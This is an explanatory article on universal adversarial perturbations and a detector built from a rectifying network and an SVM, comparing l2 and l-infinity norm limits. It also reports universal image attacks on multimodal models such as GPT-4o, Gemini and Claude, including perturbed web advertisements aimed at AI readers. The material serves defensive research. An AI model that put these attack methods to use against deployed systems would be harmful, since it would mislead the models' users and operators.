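# Detecting universal adversarial perturbations with a trained classifier, and what happens when the perturbation norm changes

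## Universal perturbations, norms and detectors

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier change its label for most of the images to which it is added. One defence leaves the classifier as it is and adds a detector, a second classifier trained to separate perturbed images from clean ones. Training the detector requires example perturbations, and whoever makes them must choose how to measure "small". Two common measures are the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker may limit a different norm from the one the defender expected. In experiments, some detectors then lose a good part of their accuracy, while others lose almost none.

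### One pattern for most images

Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial perturbations in 2013. These are changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice but can change a neural network's answer. The attack solved a new optimisation problem for every photograph, so each pattern was a per-image perturbation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one pattern can serve for most images. Write an image as a vector x of pixel values and let k(x) be the label that the target network, the classifier under attack, gives it. A vector v of the same length is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

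$$\|v\|_p \le \xi$$

$$P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition limits the pattern's p-norm, where p is 2 or infinity, to at most ξ. The second requires the pattern to be effective across the distribution of natural images, where δ is the share of failures the attacker will accept. The probability on the left of the second condition, measured on a set of test images, is called the fooling ratio. It is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the fooling ratio as the share of adversarial images that the network misclassifies.

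Once the attacker has v, they attack each image by adding v to it, which takes very little computation and no further access to the target network.

### How the algorithm builds a pattern

The search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts from a blank pattern, v = 0, and a sample of training images, 10,000 of them in the main experiments. It takes the images one by one. If the current pattern already changes the label of an image, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it looks for the shortest extra step r, in l2 norm, that carries the perturbed image over the nearest decision boundary, meaning the surface in pixel space where the network's label changes:

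$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x_i+v+r) \ne k(x_i)$$

This problem has no convenient exact solution for a deep network, so the authors used their earlier method, DeepFool. It treats the network as linear around the current point, steps towards the boundary that this approximation predicts, and repeats.

Adding the new step to v can push the pattern's norm above ξ. The algorithm therefore projects the sum onto the norm ball, the set of all patterns with norm at most ξ, by replacing it with the nearest pattern in that set. With an l2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole pattern by one factor. With an l-infinity limit, it reduces every pixel change larger than ξ to ξ and leaves the others unchanged. The algorithm then moves to the next image. A later step or projection can undo an earlier success, so the algorithm usually makes several passes over the sample.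 It stops when the fooling ratio on the sample reaches the chosen level.

The step towards the boundary minimises the l2 norm even when the attacker limits the l-infinity norm. The search is therefore the same for both types of perturbation except for the projection. This is one reason to expect some resemblance between them, and it gives some hope that a detector trained on only one type will also detect the other.

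The sample need not be large. For GoogLeNet, one of the networks in the study, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images. The images came from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, so the sample held less than one image per class on average.

### The usual limits and the original results

On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed an l2 norm of 2,000 or an l-infinity norm of 10. The average ImageNet validation image has an l2 norm of about 50,000 and an l-infinity norm of about 250, so each limit is roughly 4% of the corresponding norm. The limits are not equivalent, though, because an l2 limit bounds the total change and permits large changes in a few places, while an l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and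 Mian, 2017), which presented the first defence built specifically for this attack, used the same limits and required a fooling ratio of at least 80%.

The fooling ratios on the 50,000 validation images, none of which had gone into the search, were these:

| Target network | l2 limit of 2,000 | l-infinity limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
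| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These figures are for networks from the mid-2010s. The l-infinity patterns worked better against CaffeNet and VGG-F, while the l2 patterns worked better against the other four.

The effect of a universal perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. A universal perturbation with an l2 norm of 2,000 changed about 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random perturbations of the same norm changed only 10%. For individual validation images, most of the smallest perturbations that fool the network lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 leading directions of that subspace, again with norm 2,000, fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that were not used to find the subspace. The decision boundaries around different photographs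 evidently run in similar directions, so one well-chosen perturbation can cross many of them. Some of this geometry carries over between networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

### Universal perturbations against newer models

Recent attacks mostly target models that handle both images and text. Many of these models take their image encoder from CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) optimised one pattern against a pool of 64 CLIP encoders with an l-infinity limit of 12, then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. Averaged over eight image classification datasets, these nine encoders lost 75.6% of their clean accuracy, which is a relative drop and not a fooling ratio. The same pattern cut the captioning score of BLIP2, a vision-language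 model, by 64.1% on one standard dataset, and that of LLaVA-7B by 29.6%.

Other attacks push every image towards a label the attacker chooses. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a single CLIP model, without access to the target models, to make ImageNet classifiers label an average of 69.7% of images as "hen". But its l-infinity limit was 32, more than three times the earlier limit, and volunteers in the study could mostly see the perturbation. At a limit of 16, which nearly all the volunteers accepted as normal, the paper reports success rates of up to 84% on commercial image search and up to 80% on the chatbots tested.

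Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tested a universal pattern on images that had not been used to compute it. The success rate was 61.7% on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini-2.0, but only 15.9% on Claude. Newer models have since replaced all three. A method that computes a separate pattern for each image succeeded on GPT-4o for 93.0% of the images it had worked on, but its patterns succeeded for only 3.3% of other images. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, describe the same tradeoff, in which universal patterns are generally weaker on any given image but the attacker can reuse them.

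Reusing a perturbation matters most when the attacker cannot compute a new one during the attack. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who places perturbed advertisements on a web page without knowing which other images a model will read along with them. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) covers an attacker who prepares one pattern in advance and adds it to every camera frame that reaches a surgical robot's control policy. Other work on robots, such as *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), uses printed patches, which are plainly visible and fall outside the definition above.

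### What a detector is for

A defender who had the attacker's exact pattern could search for it directly, by measuring how strongly each incoming image correlates with it. But an attacker can use many different patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, changing only the order of the images, and got five different perturbations. The cosine of the angle between any two (their normalised inner product) was at most 0.1, so the patterns were close to perpendicular, and a stored copy of one would correlate only weakly with another. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, describes later attacks in which generative networks turn random numbers into as many new perturbations as the attacker wants, without rerunning a search.

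The five GoogLeNet patterns nevertheless looked alike, with similar textures. Patterns can look alike and still be mutually perpendicular, because even a 100-dimensional subspace has room for 100 such directions. A trained detector has to pick up the shared texture, so the main question for detection across norms is whether l2 and l-infinity patterns share enough of it.

The alternative is to retrain the target network so that the perturbations stop working. An early attempt by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had modest success. They trained VGG-F for five more epochs on data in which each image had a 50% chance of carrying one of ten universal perturbations. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network, and the fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the procedure raised the ratio to 80.0%, and further repetitions never brought it below 76.2%.

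Newer retraining methods work much better. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a universal perturbation makes activity in a network's deeper layers unusually concentrated on a few features. They fine-tuned seven networks on images altered to have this property. This cut the average success rate of perturbations aimed at a chosen label from 79% to 3%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. Forcing a chosen label is harder than changing the label to any other, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the older ones, but they show that retraining can work.

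Retraining a network requires access to its weights and a willingness to change how a working system behaves, while adding a detector requires neither. Akhtar and colleagues designed their detector as an external wrapper for networks already in service, together with a rectifying network that tries to undo the perturbation before the image reaches the target network. The detector only flags perturbed images. After an alarm, the operator can reject the image, send it to a person or pass on a cleaned copy. If the detector misses a perturbation, the target network is as vulnerable as it was before.

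### Support vector machines

The detector is often a support vector machine (SVM). It works on features, a short list of numbers that the defender computes from each image. Real detectors use many features, but two are enough to show the principle.

Suppose the first feature measures how strongly neighbouring pixels differ and the second how regularly a texture repeats, both in arbitrary units. Three clean training images have the values (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and three perturbed ones have (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 3). Many straight lines separate the two groups. The SVM uses the one with the widest empty band around it, which here is the line where the two features add up to 4.5. The band runs from a sum of 3, where it touches the clean images at (1, 2) and (2, 1), to a sum of 6, where it touches the perturbed image at (3, 3). Its width, about 2.1 units, is the margin. The three images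 on its edges are the support vectors, and they alone determine the line. Moving the other three would not change the line as long as each stayed on its own side of the band.

The trained SVM then gives any new image a score:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 + x_2) - 3$$

A positive score means "perturbed" and a negative score means "clean", with the edges of the band at +1 and −1. The basic training procedure finds the weights w and offset b that maximize the margin, 2/‖w‖, while keeping every training image on the correct side of the band. Real groups overlap, so practical versions allow some violations and add a penalty for each one. The defender chooses the size of the penalty.

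A straight line does not always suffice. If the clean images clustered around one point and the perturbed ones lay on all sides of them, no line would separate the groups. A third feature, the squared distance from the centre of the cluster, would solve the problem: a flat cut through the three-dimensional space separates them, and on the original sheet of paper that cut appears as a circle. A kernel achieves this kind of thing without anyone writing down the extra features. It is a function K that compares two images and returns the inner product they would have in the larger space. The score becomes a weighted sum of comparisons with the support vectors:

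$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

Here y is +1 for perturbed training images and −1 for clean ones, and the α are weights found in training. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), is close to 1 for near-identical images and close to 0 for very different ones.

An SVM returns a score for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. In the straight-line example, suppose an unfamiliar perturbation raises the first feature and leaves the second at zero. At (4, 0) the score is −1/3, so the detector classifies the image as clean. At (7, 0) the score is +5/3, higher than that of the training image at (3, 3), so the detector catches it. An unfamiliar perturbation can therefore be harder or easier to catch than a familiar one, depending on which side of the learned boundary it lands. With a Gaussian kernel, all the comparisons fade to zero far from the training images,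 so the classification there depends on b alone.

### Measuring a detector

The hit rate, H, is the share of perturbed images that the detector flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of clean images that it flags, which matches the usual definition for attack detectors in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016). Moving the threshold on the SVM's score raises both rates or lowers both. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, mixes them in proportions that depend on the test set. If a share q of the images carries a perturbation,

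$$\text{accuracy} = qH + (1-q)(1-F)$$

Experiments on universal perturbations usually perturb half the test images (q = 1/2). Accuracy is then the average of H and 1 − F, which has the advantage that guessing scores 50%. But detectors with the same accuracy can perform very differently when perturbed images are rare. The three imaginary detectors below each have an accuracy of 95% when half the images are perturbed. The last three columns give their results for a stream of a million images, 100 of them perturbed.

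| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Perturbed images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 90.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, qH / (qH + (1 − q)F). When q is tiny, clean images far outnumber perturbed ones, so the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on F. For half the alarms to be real at a hit rate of 95%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean test images. Accuracy on the stream is also uninformative, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

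The argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a classifier for malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, and attributes them to the rarity of real attacks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still have a false alarm rate of around 1%.

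Nobody has a good estimate of how rare universal perturbations are in real image streams. If an attacker perturbs every frame of a camera feed, the defender can wait for several alarms in a row before acting. It is unclear how much this helps, because neighbouring frames resemble each other, so false alarms will also tend to come in runs.

Half-perturbed test sets are still useful for comparing norm types, provided the reader remembers that accuracy averages over the clean and perturbed halves. If only the perturbations change, and the detector, its threshold and the clean images stay the same, the false alarm rate cannot change. Any drop in accuracy then comes from the perturbed half, so a 10-point drop in accuracy means a 20-point drop in the hit rate.

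## How a rectifying network and a support vector machine detect a perturbation

At the usual l2 limit, a universal perturbation has less than 0.2% of the energy (squared norm) of an average image, so a classifier trained on raw pixels would respond mainly to the content of the photograph. Akhtar and colleagues therefore first trained a network to remove perturbations, then trained an SVM to classify each image by what the network had removed from it.

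### The rectifying network

The rectifying network, R, comes before the target network. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and outputs another of the same size. Its first layer is a convolution, which slides 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Five residual blocks follow. Each block passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the input, so the layers only have to learn a correction. Two more convolutional layers reduce the 64 channels to 16 and then to the three colour channels.

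The paper gives the filter size only for the layers outside the blocks. If the blocks also use 3-by-3 filters, each output pixel depends on a window of 27 by 27 input pixels, less than 2% of the image. The rectifying network could then pick out a local texture but could not compare the image with a whole stored pattern.

Akhtar and colleagues trained R while it was attached to the target network. Write x for a clean training image, z for the version that enters R (either x itself or x with a perturbation added), and k(x) for the target network's label for the clean image. The training minimises

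$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(k(x_i)\mid R(z_i)\big)$$

where p is the probability that the target network gives to that label when it receives R's output. Suppose the target network labels a clean photograph "dog". If the joint network gives "dog" a probability of only 0.2 for the perturbed version, that image adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to 0.11.

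Training changes only the weights of R and leaves the target network frozen. The defender still needs access to the target network's weights, because training R requires calculating how the target network's output depends on R's output.

R is trained to recover the label that the target network gives the clean image, whether or not that label is correct. GoogLeNet classifies about 69% of the clean test images correctly, and R is not trained to improve on that. Because the loss contains no term for the pixels, R may alter an image in any way that preserves the label, and what it removes need not be the perturbation itself.

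About half the training images were clean, so that R would learn not to damage them. Training used batches of 64 images and at least five passes over the data. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by 10% after every 1,000 batches.

### Making 250 perturbations from 20

Training R requires many different perturbations, but computing one real perturbation for GoogLeNet took several hours. For each target network, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 real perturbations of each norm type and set five aside for testing. They added 230 synthetic perturbations to the other 20, for a total of 250.

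A synthetic perturbation is the end point of a random walk. The algorithm first rescales the 20 real patterns to an l2 norm of 1, which gives unit vectors u₁ to u₂₀. Starting from a blank pattern s = 0, it repeatedly picks one of these vectors at random and takes a step of random length a in that direction:

$$s \leftarrow s + a\,u_j, \qquad a > 0$$

The two norm types have different rules for the length of the step and for when to stop:

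| | l2 version | l-infinity version |
|---|---|---|
| Step length a | random, from 0 to the remaining distance, 2,000 − ‖s‖₂ | random, from 0 to 10 |
| The walk stops when | the l2 norm reaches 2,000 | the l-infinity norm reaches 10 |
| The algorithm keeps s if | always | its l2 norm is at least the average for the real l-infinity patterns |
| Time for 230 patterns | about 1 minute | nearly 10 minutes |

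The l-infinity version needs the extra test because a pattern can reach the limit at one pixel while remaining weak everywhere else. Akhtar and colleagues report that this test also makes that version take longer.

An l2 walk toward a norm of 2,000 might begin with a step of 1,200 along one real pattern, which leaves a distance of 800. If the second step is 400 along a perpendicular pattern, the norm becomes √(1,200² + 400²) ≈ 1,265, and the next step can be up to 735 long. Since no step is longer than the remaining distance, the norm cannot exceed 2,000. Strictly, it can never quite reach 2,000 either, so a working program must rely on rounding or a small tolerance. The first step has an average length of 1,000, so the patterns drawn first tend to dominate the mixture.

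All the steps are positive, so each synthetic pattern stays among the directions of the real ones. This constraint is based on a theoretical result by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that a network's decision boundaries are strongly curved along certain directions shared by many images, and that small universal perturbations exist along those directions. However, the random walk does not use the target network, so the algorithm does not guarantee that a synthetic pattern has a high fooling ratio.

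Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, used a simpler method to make 2,000 synthetic perturbations from 25 real ones. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces s with a weighted average of itself and a randomly chosen real pattern v:

$$s \leftarrow \alpha v + (1-\alpha)s, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The procedure stops when the l2 norm of the mixture s exceeds the smallest l2 norm among the real patterns. If no real pattern changes a pixel by more than 10, their weighted average cannot either, so the same procedure works for both norm types. However, the patterns are not mixed very thoroughly. Averaging nearly perpendicular patterns shrinks the l2 norm, so a mixture can pass the threshold only when one real pattern dominates it.

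Akhtar and colleagues built the training set by taking five crops from each of 40,000 ImageNet images, which gave 200,000 crops. They added a randomly chosen perturbation to each crop with probability one half. If all 250 perturbations were equally likely to be chosen, only about 8,000 of the roughly 100,000 perturbed crops carried a real perturbation rather than a synthetic one. Training therefore relied mostly on synthetic perturbations, while the test perturbations were all real. The researchers trained the whole defence twice for each target network, once with l2 perturbations and once with l-infinity perturbations.

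### From the residual to the features

After training R, the defender subtracts its output from its input. The difference is the residual:

$$e(z) = z - R(z)$$

With a perfect rectifying network, the residual would be zero for a clean image and v for an image carrying the perturbation v. In practice, R also makes small changes to clean images, and it may leave part of a perturbation in place if that part does not affect the label. The SVM therefore has to distinguish residuals that contain only the changes R makes to any image from residuals that also contain what R removes in response to a perturbation.

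The defender converts the residual to grey and applies the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites it as a sum of cosine patterns of different frequencies. For a grey image g with d rows and d columns, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In a form equivalent to the one in *RobPI* (2026), the formula is

$$E_{m,n} = \sum_{i,j} c_m(i)\,c_n(j)\,g_{i,j}, \qquad c_m(i) = \alpha_m\cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{d}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

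where i and j number the rows and columns from 0 to d − 1, and α is √(1/d) when its index is 0 and √(2/d) otherwise. The coefficient E₀,₀ measures the overall brightness of the residual. Larger values of m and n correspond to finer variation down and across the image. The features are the logarithms of the absolute coefficients:

$$\phi_{m,n} = \log|E_{m,n}|$$

A residual of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients, so the SVM receives 50,176 features for each image.

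These steps discard some information. Converting to grey removes any colour change that leaves the brightness the same. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so a residual and its negative have identical features. The logarithm keeps the largest coefficients from dominating by reducing 1,000 to 6.9 and 10 to 2.3.

Akhtar and colleagues had also tried using the DCT to remove perturbations directly, by deleting the perturbed image's coefficients below some threshold. They tested this on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images carrying l2 perturbations. The best threshold gave 47.9% accuracy, compared with 66.0% with the rectifying network and 69.3% on the clean images. Deleting coefficients also blurred the images, and it was hard to choose a threshold without knowing whether an image was perturbed. The final design therefore uses the DCT only for detection.

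### A worked example

For a residual of 2 by 2 pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the DCT formula reduces to four sums:

$$E_{0,0}=\tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad E_{0,1}=\tfrac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad E_{1,0}=\tfrac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad E_{1,1}=\tfrac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

They measure overall brightness, the difference between left and right, the difference between top and bottom, and the strength of a checkerboard pattern. The table shows them applied to three residuals, using natural logarithms.

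| Residual | Top row | Bottom row | Coefficients, in the order above | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, −2 | −4, 2 | 2, 2, 4, 8 | 0.69, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 |
| B | 8, 2 | 4, 2 | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 2.08, 1.39, 0.69, 0.69 |
| A doubled | 16, −4 | −8, 4 | 4, 4, 8, 16 | 1.39, 1.39, 2.08, 2.77 |

Residuals A and B have the same l2 norm, √88 ≈ 9.4, and the same l-infinity norm, 8. They differ only in the signs of two pixels, but A is mostly checkerboard and B is mostly uniform brightness, a difference that shows clearly in the features.

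Doubling A adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to every feature. In general, multiplying a residual by a positive number c multiplies every coefficient by c, so

$$\log|c\,E_{m,n}| = \log c + \log|E_{m,n}|$$

The overall strength of the residual thus shifts all the features by the same amount, while its distribution over frequencies determines the differences between them. An SVM can use either. A score equal to the last feature minus the first is +1.39 for A, −1.39 for B and +1.39 for A doubled, so it depends only on the distribution. The average of the four features is 1.21 for both A and B, and 1.91 for A doubled, so in this example it reflects only the strength.

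For any linear SVM, multiplying the residual by c changes the score by log c times the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to zero, scaling the residual does not change the score. If the sum is positive, scaling the residual up always moves the score toward "perturbed", and a weaker residual is easier to miss. Akhtar and colleagues do not report the weights, so it is unclear how much their detector depends on the residual's overall strength.

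A coefficient of zero has no logarithm, so a program can add a small constant to each coefficient's absolute value before taking the logarithm. The scaling rule then holds closely only for coefficients much larger than that constant.

### Why a stronger perturbation need not scale the residual

The scaling rule applies to the residual, but the attacker controls the perturbation. The residual of a perturbed image has two parts:

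$$e(x+v) = e(x) + \big[v - \big(R(x+v) - R(x)\big)\big]$$

The first part is what R removes from the clean image. The second is the perturbation minus whatever remains of it in R's output. Even if R were linear, doubling v would double only the second part, so the whole residual would not double. The features would follow the scaling rule closely only at frequencies where the second part was much larger than the first.

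R is also nonlinear because its residual blocks use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. A stronger perturbation can therefore activate different units, and R may remove a larger or smaller share of it. Borkar and colleagues found that R was much less successful at restoring CaffeNet's labels when they raised the l-infinity limit from 10 to 15. Akhtar and colleagues write that their detector catches stronger perturbations more easily. This is plausible if the SVM gives positive weight to overall strength, but the scaling rule alone does not imply it.

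### The support vector machine

The last step in training is to fit an SVM to the features of the clean and perturbed training images. Neither the paper nor its supplement states which kernel the authors used, how heavily they penalised training errors, or whether they rescaled the features first.

Later descriptions do not settle whether the classifier is linear. Goel and Moulin (2020), in *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, call it linear, but they describe the version they retrained for their own experiments only as an SVM. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, mentions a separately trained detector without naming its type. It specifies a Gaussian (radial basis function) kernel for another detector, SafetyNet, which examines activity inside the target network.

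A linear SVM is more convenient than a kernel SVM for a training set this large. Comparing every pair of 200,000 images would produce 40 billion kernel values, or about 160 gigabytes at four bytes each. But software can calculate the values as needed or train on a subset, so the size of the training set is only weak evidence that the SVM is linear.

The kernel affects how an SVM scores unfamiliar perturbations. Far from the training examples, a linear SVM can still give a high score, while a Gaussian SVM's score approaches its fixed offset b. Any explanation of the detector's results on the other norm type has to allow for both possibilities.

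Goel and Moulin also criticise the detector for being hard to interpret, because its output depends on the many layers of R. More recent detectors often combine simple classifiers with features that are easier to inspect. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 51 features, including measures of frequency, gradients, edges and texture, and needs no access to the target network's internals. The frequency and gradient features contributed most to its decisions.

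*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes a method, related to the residual idea, that modifies an image in controlled ways and measures how the outputs of several deepfake detectors change. The changes in any one detector separated clean from adversarial images poorly, but a simple classifier given 24 measurements separated them well. The classifier also raised false alarms on nearly all real photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs. JPEG compression rounds DCT coefficients, so a detector trained on the DCT of a residual might have a similar problem.

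### From verdict to label

For a new image z, the complete procedure is:

1. Pass z through R and calculate the residual, z − R(z).
2. Convert the residual to grey, apply the DCT and take the logarithm of each absolute coefficient.
3. Give these features to the SVM.
4. If the SVM classifies the image as perturbed, send R(z) to the target network. Otherwise, send z.

R therefore processes every image, but the target network receives R's output only when the detector flags a perturbation, because rectifying clean images sometimes reduces accuracy, by 1–2% in the reported experiments.

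Missing a perturbed image does much more harm than raising a false alarm. When GoogLeNet's test images carried l2 perturbations, rectification brought its accuracy to 66.0%, and the relative gain that Akhtar and colleagues report implies an accuracy of about 15% without it. Missing a perturbed image therefore lowers expected accuracy on that image by about 50 percentage points, while a false alarm lowers it by one or two. If the only goal is to get as many labels right as possible, rectifying an image is worthwhile once the probability that it is perturbed exceeds a few per cent. A false alarm also does far less harm here than in a system where each alarm takes up a person's time, so the defender could reasonably choose a threshold below the usual score of zero.

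The detector improves the final labels correspondingly modestly. Akhtar and colleagues compared rectifying every image with rectifying only those the detector flagged, using test sets in which half the images were perturbed with the same norm type as in training. They expressed accuracy as a share of the target network's accuracy on clean images. Using the detector raised this share by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points across three target networks and both norm types. For VGG-F with l2 perturbations, for example, it rose from 93.2% to 95.5%. The defence's headline success rate, 97.5% in the preprint and 96.4% in the 2018 published version, is a share of this kind and not the detector's accuracy.

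Borkar and colleagues tested the same defence on two more target networks with l-infinity perturbations. The share was the same with and without the detector, at 69.0% for VGG-16 and 83.4% for ResNet-152. This could mean that rectification did no harm to clean images, or that the detector flagged almost everything. The whole defence can therefore score well with a poor detector, so comparing norm types requires the detector's own accuracy.

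## What an l2 or l-infinity limit does to a perturbation

A detector trained on perturbations with one type of norm limit can lose accuracy on the other type only if the two differ in the features it uses. The limit affects how much energy a perturbation has and how evenly that energy spreads over the pixels, which can in turn affect the frequencies the detector examines.

### Converting between the norms

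For any pattern v with d values,

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_\infty$$

A perturbation's l2 norm equals its l-infinity norm when only one value changes. When every value changes by the same amount, the l2 norm is the l-infinity norm multiplied by the square root of the number of values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so an l-infinity limit of 10 allows an l2 norm of up to about 3,880. This is nearly twice the usual l2 limit of 2,000. An l2 limit of 2,000 would allow a single value to change by the full pixel range of 255.

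Dividing the l2 norm by √d gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to picture. Akhtar and colleagues measured the l2 norms of their l-infinity perturbations and used these norms to explain some of the detector's errors. The norms averaged about 2,400 for GoogLeNet and 2,850 for both CaffeNet and VGG-F.

| Perturbation | l2 norm | Root-mean-square change | Energy, relative to the l2 limit |
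|---|---|---|---|
| At the l2 limit | 2,000 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| l-infinity, GoogLeNet | 2,400 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| l-infinity, CaffeNet and VGG-F | 2,850 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Every value changed by 10 | 3,880 | 10.0 | 3.8 |

Both limits are about 4% of the corresponding image norm, but the l-infinity perturbations have considerably more energy. Their energy is still far below the maximum that the l-infinity limit allows. In a pattern with an l2 norm of 2,400, at most 38% of the values can be at the limit of 10, because those values alone would account for all the energy. For a norm of 2,850, the figure is at most 54%.

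Some per-image attacks come much closer to the maximum. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses an l-infinity limit of 3/255, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and an l2 limit of 5. It reports that the two are approximately equal in practice, as one would expect if the l-infinity attack pushed nearly every value to its limit.

Most patterns allowed by one limit break the other. If each value is random between −10 and 10, the l2 norm is almost always close to 2,240, which exceeds the l2 limit of 2,000. A random pattern with an l2 norm of 2,000 has about 5% of its values beyond ±10. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses similar geometry to conclude that if adversarial examples were uniformly distributed in a high-dimensional space, a perfect defence against l-infinity attacks would have zero probability of protecting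 against l2 attacks. But real attacks do not pick points uniformly. On an undefended network, the same paper found that most l2 examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, satisfied both limits.

### The best perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights w changes its score by w · v when an attacker adds v to the image. Suppose the attacker wants the largest possible increase. With an l2 limit of ξ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

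$$w\cdot v \le \|w\|_2\,\|v\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w\|_2, \qquad \text{with equality when } v=\xi\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}$$

The best perturbation is proportional to the weights, so it changes influential pixels a lot and unimportant ones very little.

With an l-infinity limit, every pixel has its own allowance, and saving on one pixel does not permit a larger change to another. Each product of a weight and a change is at most ξ times the size of the weight, so

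$$w\cdot v \le \xi\sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \text{with equality when } v=\xi\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

Here the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full amount and uses only the signs of the weights.

For the weights (6, −3, 2) and an l-infinity limit of 7, the best perturbation is (7, −7, 7), which has an l2 norm of 12.1 and raises the score by 77. With an l2 limit of 12.1 instead, the best perturbation is (10.4, −5.2, 3.5), which raises the score by 85. The two perturbations have the same signs and point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.91.

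In general, that cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2}$$

If the weights follow a normal distribution, the cosine between the l2 and l-infinity patterns is about 0.80 for a large image. If one weight is much larger than all the others, the cosine can fall almost to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values, or 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The difference between the norm types therefore depends on how evenly the classifier's sensitivity is spread over the pixels. Even at a cosine of 0.80, the pixel values clearly differ, because the l-infinity pattern has only two values and the l2 pattern has a range of them.

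Deep networks show a similar contrast. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calculated how much each region of a perturbation contributed to an attack. In l2 attacks, the regions that contributed most were also changed the most, but in l-infinity attacks, the size of a region's change was a poor guide to its contribution.

The linear model has a serious weakness when it comes to universal perturbations. If a two-class linear classifier gives each label to half the images, a single vector can change at most half the labels, because it moves images of one class towards the boundary and images of the other class away from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, therefore let the attacker choose between v and −v for each image. They assumed that the boundary is flat near each image, that all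 images are the same distance r from it, and that the directions of the shortest steps across it lie in a subspace with m dimensions. They proved that some pattern then fails on at most a share δ of images and has an l2 norm of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}\,r$$

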